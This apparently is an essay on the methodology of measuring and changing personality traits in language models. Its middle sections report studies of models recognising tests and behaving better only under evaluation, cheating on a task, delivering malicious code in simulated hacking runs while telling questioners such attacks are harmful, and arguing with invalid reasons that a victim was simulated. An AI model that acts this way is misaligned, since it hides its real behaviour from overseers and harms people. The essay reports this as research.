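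A persona instruction has the same ambiguity. "You are very extraverted" could mean that only extraversion has changed, or that the character is the kind of person who is usually extraverted. On the second reading, the model may also infer that the character is younger, happier and works in sales. If its answers then become more cheerful, this may only show that the model has learned that extraverts tend to be cheerful, not that a change in extraversion caused the cheerfulness.

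Broad-acting interventions in people also change more than the intended trait, but in a different way. Coaching a woman to talk to strangers may also have real effects on her mood and self-esteem. But it can't change her age or childhood, and random assignment makes such facts similar across groups. A character in a prompt has no age or childhood until the model supplies one, and the model can supply a different one for each condition. Random assignment can't prevent this because the trait text itself produces the difference.

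Specifying more of the background only partly solves the problem. When Gui and Toubia gave each simulated customer an age, an income and other such details, the predictions improved but were still wrong. When they also stated the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than its rival, whereas real shoppers often don't compare prices. In another test, they increased the number of personal details in stages from 14 to 30, and the predictions got better at first and then worse, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned.

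Their own remedy is to disclose the design. The new prompt stated that the price came at random from a given range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the randomisation. Prediction errors fell in every model they tried, by 1% to over 60%. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual purchase probabilities for GPT-4o mini. For the two versions with further training, the training and test prompts either both hid the design or both disclosed it.

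| Version of the model | Design hidden | Design disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Trained on the survey answers | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| Trained on the survey answers and unrelated Amazon purchases | 0.233 | 0.120 |

Disclosure seems to help most when the training data mix experiments with ordinary records, because the prompt then indicates which kind of data applies. Without further training, the error was still 40 percentage points, so disclosure alone did not make the model forecast well. The new prompt also changed the model's role from "a customer" to an expert who predicts customers, and some of the improvement may come from that change. The remedy is therefore a broad intervention too, since it alters more than disclosure.

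This remedy reverses good practice with people, where researchers hide the design so that participants can't act on it. It suits studies that use a model to predict human behaviour, since the predictions should take the experiment's design into account. It is much less suitable for studying the model's own behaviour, because it reveals exactly what is being tested. A researcher can instead use Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank check, giving each text to a separate copy of the model and asking for the character's age, job and mood. If the answers differ between texts, the texts have changed more than the trait.

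### Hidden aims and recognised tests

Hudson could give students tidying tasks without mentioning conscientiousness, but a persona instruction states the desired answer. Instructions and inventory items also share trait words, which may account for part of a higher score. Researchers can avoid naming the trait by showing it in a story. With steering or further training, the context contains no instruction.

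Even then, a model may recognise that it is in a test. Orne found in one study that only human participants who could state the hypothesis showed the effect, and there is a parallel in models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or a wrong one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. A model's results therefore probably depend on what it takes the test to be about.

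A small experiment on a newer model seems to conflict with this. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports taking a task that tempts models to cheat and adding one line to tell them it belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. The results may be compatible, because the added line gives models a hint about what the test measures as well as revealing that it is a test. Fable 5.2 may also respond more to such hints than the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied.

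Apparent improvements are hard to interpret when models can recognize tests. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never. But the newer Anthropic models also mentioned far more often that their alignment might be under test. The researchers could not tell whether these models had become safer or better at noticing this kind of test.

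It is difficult to count how often a model recognises a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the challenge was for, it named alignment in 45% of its answers. The 2% excludes any suspicions the model didn't write down, while the 45% may include guesses that the question prompted. A question probably prompted similar guesses in the professor-priming study, when students said there could be a link between the writing and the quiz.

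Researchers can check a model's activations for signs that it recognises a test without saying so, which they can't do with people. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, internal measurements linked a specific choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could estimate this by steering some copies of the model away from the internal pattern for test recognition, steering others along random directions, and comparing what they do.

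The direction of the bias isn't obvious, because recognising a simulation can have the opposite effect from recognising an alignment test. A model that treats everyone it deals with as simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people. In the simulated hacking runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% that the results it received were fabricated, and tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think these results clearly show what it would do on the real internet, but they recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence, partly because some models state that they are in a simulation even in real use.

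### Answers that sound acceptable

People often describe themselves as they would like to be. Training can produce the same pattern in a model, whether or not the model wants anything, by rewarding answers that users and developers approve of. Han and colleagues found that trait scores shifted in a flattering direction after assistant training, which fits this pattern. The scores could reflect better behaviour, or only what models have learned to write when asked about themselves.

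The AISI experiments show how far a model's answers can differ from its behaviour. When asked about the attack, Mythos 5 gave the acceptable answer that the attack would harm a real person, while copies of it kept attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this.

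Other answers seemed biased toward completing the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. It resembles the bias of a participant who has done three months of exercises and wants to believe that they worked.

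Some remedies used in studies of people also work for language models with little change. Researchers can include questionnaire items about a trait's drawbacks, or make the model choose between two equally flattering statements. Neither method shows whether the model would act on its answers, so researchers also need to record its behaviour in a context without a questionnaire.

### Raters and internal measurements

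Raters of a model can read everything it wrote without knowing which condition it was in, whereas friends who rate a human participant have known her for years, may want her to succeed and see only part of her life. The rater of a model is often another model. Martorell and Bianchi steered pairs of responses in opposite directions, then showed each pair in random order to a model that picked the response that better expressed the state. This rater's accuracy ranged from 63% to 97% across the eight models and four states, with a median of 82%.

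Researchers can't always hide the condition from raters. A reply that begins "As an outgoing person, I'd love to help" reveals which text the model received. A model used as a rater may have learned the same stereotypes as the model it rates, and give high scores for exclamation marks and party anecdotes. Outcomes that need less judgement are safer, such as whether the model gave in to a user or how many risky cards it turned over.

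Researchers can also try to measure a trait without asking the model about itself. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, have a model respond under an instruction to show a trait, an instruction to avoid it and a neutral instruction. A judge scores the first two sets of responses from 0 to 100. The activations then show how far the neutral responses lie along the line between the two extremes:

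trait score = low score + position × (high score − low score)

If the judge gives the introverted responses 10 and the extraverted ones 90, and the neutral activations lie 60% of the way from the introverted activations to the extraverted ones, the model's extraversion score is 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58. Ma and colleagues report that rewording the questions or the role-play instructions changes these scores much less than it changes questionnaire scores.

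A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. The two ends of this scale come from persona instructions, so the score shows where the model's ordinary activity lies between two characters it can play. Researchers who use the score also assume that judged extraversion rises roughly in a straight line between those two ends. To validate the score, they would have to show that it predicts behaviour under neutral instructions.

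Asking a model to rate itself changes its activations. Martorell and Bianchi found that internal scores at the start of successive ordinary responses correlated at 0.50, but only at 0.12 when one of the two responses answered a rating question. Internal measurements avoid this problem with self-ratings because researchers can read the activations before asking anything.

### Follow-up and separate items

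With people, a follow-up shows whether a change outlasts the programme. Repeating the test on a model in a new context, after removing a persona instruction or steering, shows nothing, because the weights never changed and the scores must return to where they were. A more informative test is to delete the instruction but keep the answers the model wrote under it. If later answers are still extraverted, the model's own text is sustaining the persona, much as a person's new self-image might sustain a habit.

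The effects of further training stay in a model's weights, so a follow-up test six months later would add nothing. The equivalent of a good follow-up is a test in situations unlike the training examples. Anthropic found that some kinds of training worked far better than others in such tests.

An item-level test is easy to run on a model but hard to interpret. Researchers can present each item in a fresh context and collect hundreds of answers, so they can measure precisely how much its score rises. But they also need factor loadings to compare the rises with, and loadings are calculated from differences between individuals, which a single model doesn't provide. Researchers could estimate the loadings from many models, or from one model playing many characters.

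Loadings from played characters mostly reflect what the model has learned about people. If human extraverts like parties more than they like being cheerful, the extraverts a model plays will too. A trait text could then raise item scores exactly in proportion to their loadings because the model has reproduced a familiar pattern. The PEACH trial failed this kind of test, but a model might pass it even if no single internal variable produced its answers. A better test would keep the trait text in place and hold one direction in the activations at its usual value. If all the rises then disappear, but remain when random directions are held constant instead, the answers probably depend on that direction.

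### An invented trial with a placebo text

Suppose researchers give a model a text about an extravert, a placebo text of equal length about someone's daily routine, or no text. It fills in a five-point extraversion inventory. In separate contexts with the same texts, it takes part in group conversations, and raters who don't know the condition score how extraverted its replies are. These figures are invented:

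| Outcome | Trait text | Placebo text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in inventory score, compared with no text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Behaviour rating, trait text compared with placebo | | | 0.1 |

A placebo text that doesn't mention the trait raises the inventory score by 0.7 points, more than half of the 1.2-point rise with the trait text. Without the placebo, researchers would have attributed the whole rise to the trait text. The placebo's share can be even larger in people. In *Can personality be deliberately changed?*, the placebo raised self-rated extraversion about as much as the training did.

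The remaining 0.5 points depend on the trait text's content, but they don't necessarily reflect a change in a trait. The text describes an extravert and the inventory's items are about extraversion, so the model can score higher by continuing that description.

The behaviour rating is a better test, and it rose by only a fifth as much. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a point on one scale needn't equal a point on the other, and broad traits predict particular behaviours weakly even in people. Researchers could calibrate the behaviour scale by giving the model detailed instructions on how to behave in a group conversation. If those raised the rating by 2 points, the trait text's 0.1 would be about a twentieth of the rise that instructions can produce. The behaviour figure also leaves out any effect that the trait text shares with the placebo text, so if both made the replies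 more sociable, only a comparison with no text would reveal it.

So the trial would show that the trait text changes self-description for reasons beyond the presence of a text. It might also show an effect on behaviour, depending on how much independent evidence supports the 0.1 figure.

### A thousand answers from one model

Suppose the behaviour ratings in each condition come from 20 conversation prompts with 50 samples each. That makes 1,000 replies, but replies to the same prompt resemble one another. If their within-prompt correlation is 0.3, the effective number of observations is:

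1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 15.7 ≈ 64

The 49 is the number of other replies to the same prompt. More samples from the same prompts add almost nothing, whereas more prompts help a great deal:

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total replies | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

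Suppose the behaviour ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. If we treat all 1,000 replies in each condition as independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.1 is 0.01 to 0.19, which looks like a small but real effect. With 64 effective observations per condition, the interval is −0.25 to 0.45, which includes zero.

That second interval is too wide if both conditions use the same 20 prompts, because a prompt that invites chatty replies does so in both. Researchers can instead calculate the difference between conditions for each prompt and analyse the 20 differences. If those have a standard deviation of 0.4, the interval is −0.09 to 0.29, which still includes zero. Martorell and Bianchi's statistical model of 8,000 responses also accounted for similarities between responses from the same conversation or topic, and they calculated the uncertainty of several estimates by resampling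 whole topics.

Even with these corrections, the sample is still one model. All 64 observations come from the same weights, so they resemble 64 observations of one person. An advantage is that researchers compare the model with itself and don't have to infer change from differences between individuals. A developer who wants to know how a trait text affects its own model can test just that model with many prompts.

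Claims about language models in general need tests on many models. In the gambling experiment, anger had opposite effects on a Qwen model and a GPT model, so a researcher who tested only one could have collected thousands of samples and still been wrong about the other. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they aren't fully independent. The eight models that Martorell and Bianchi tested come from three families and may therefore amount to fewer than eight independent participants.
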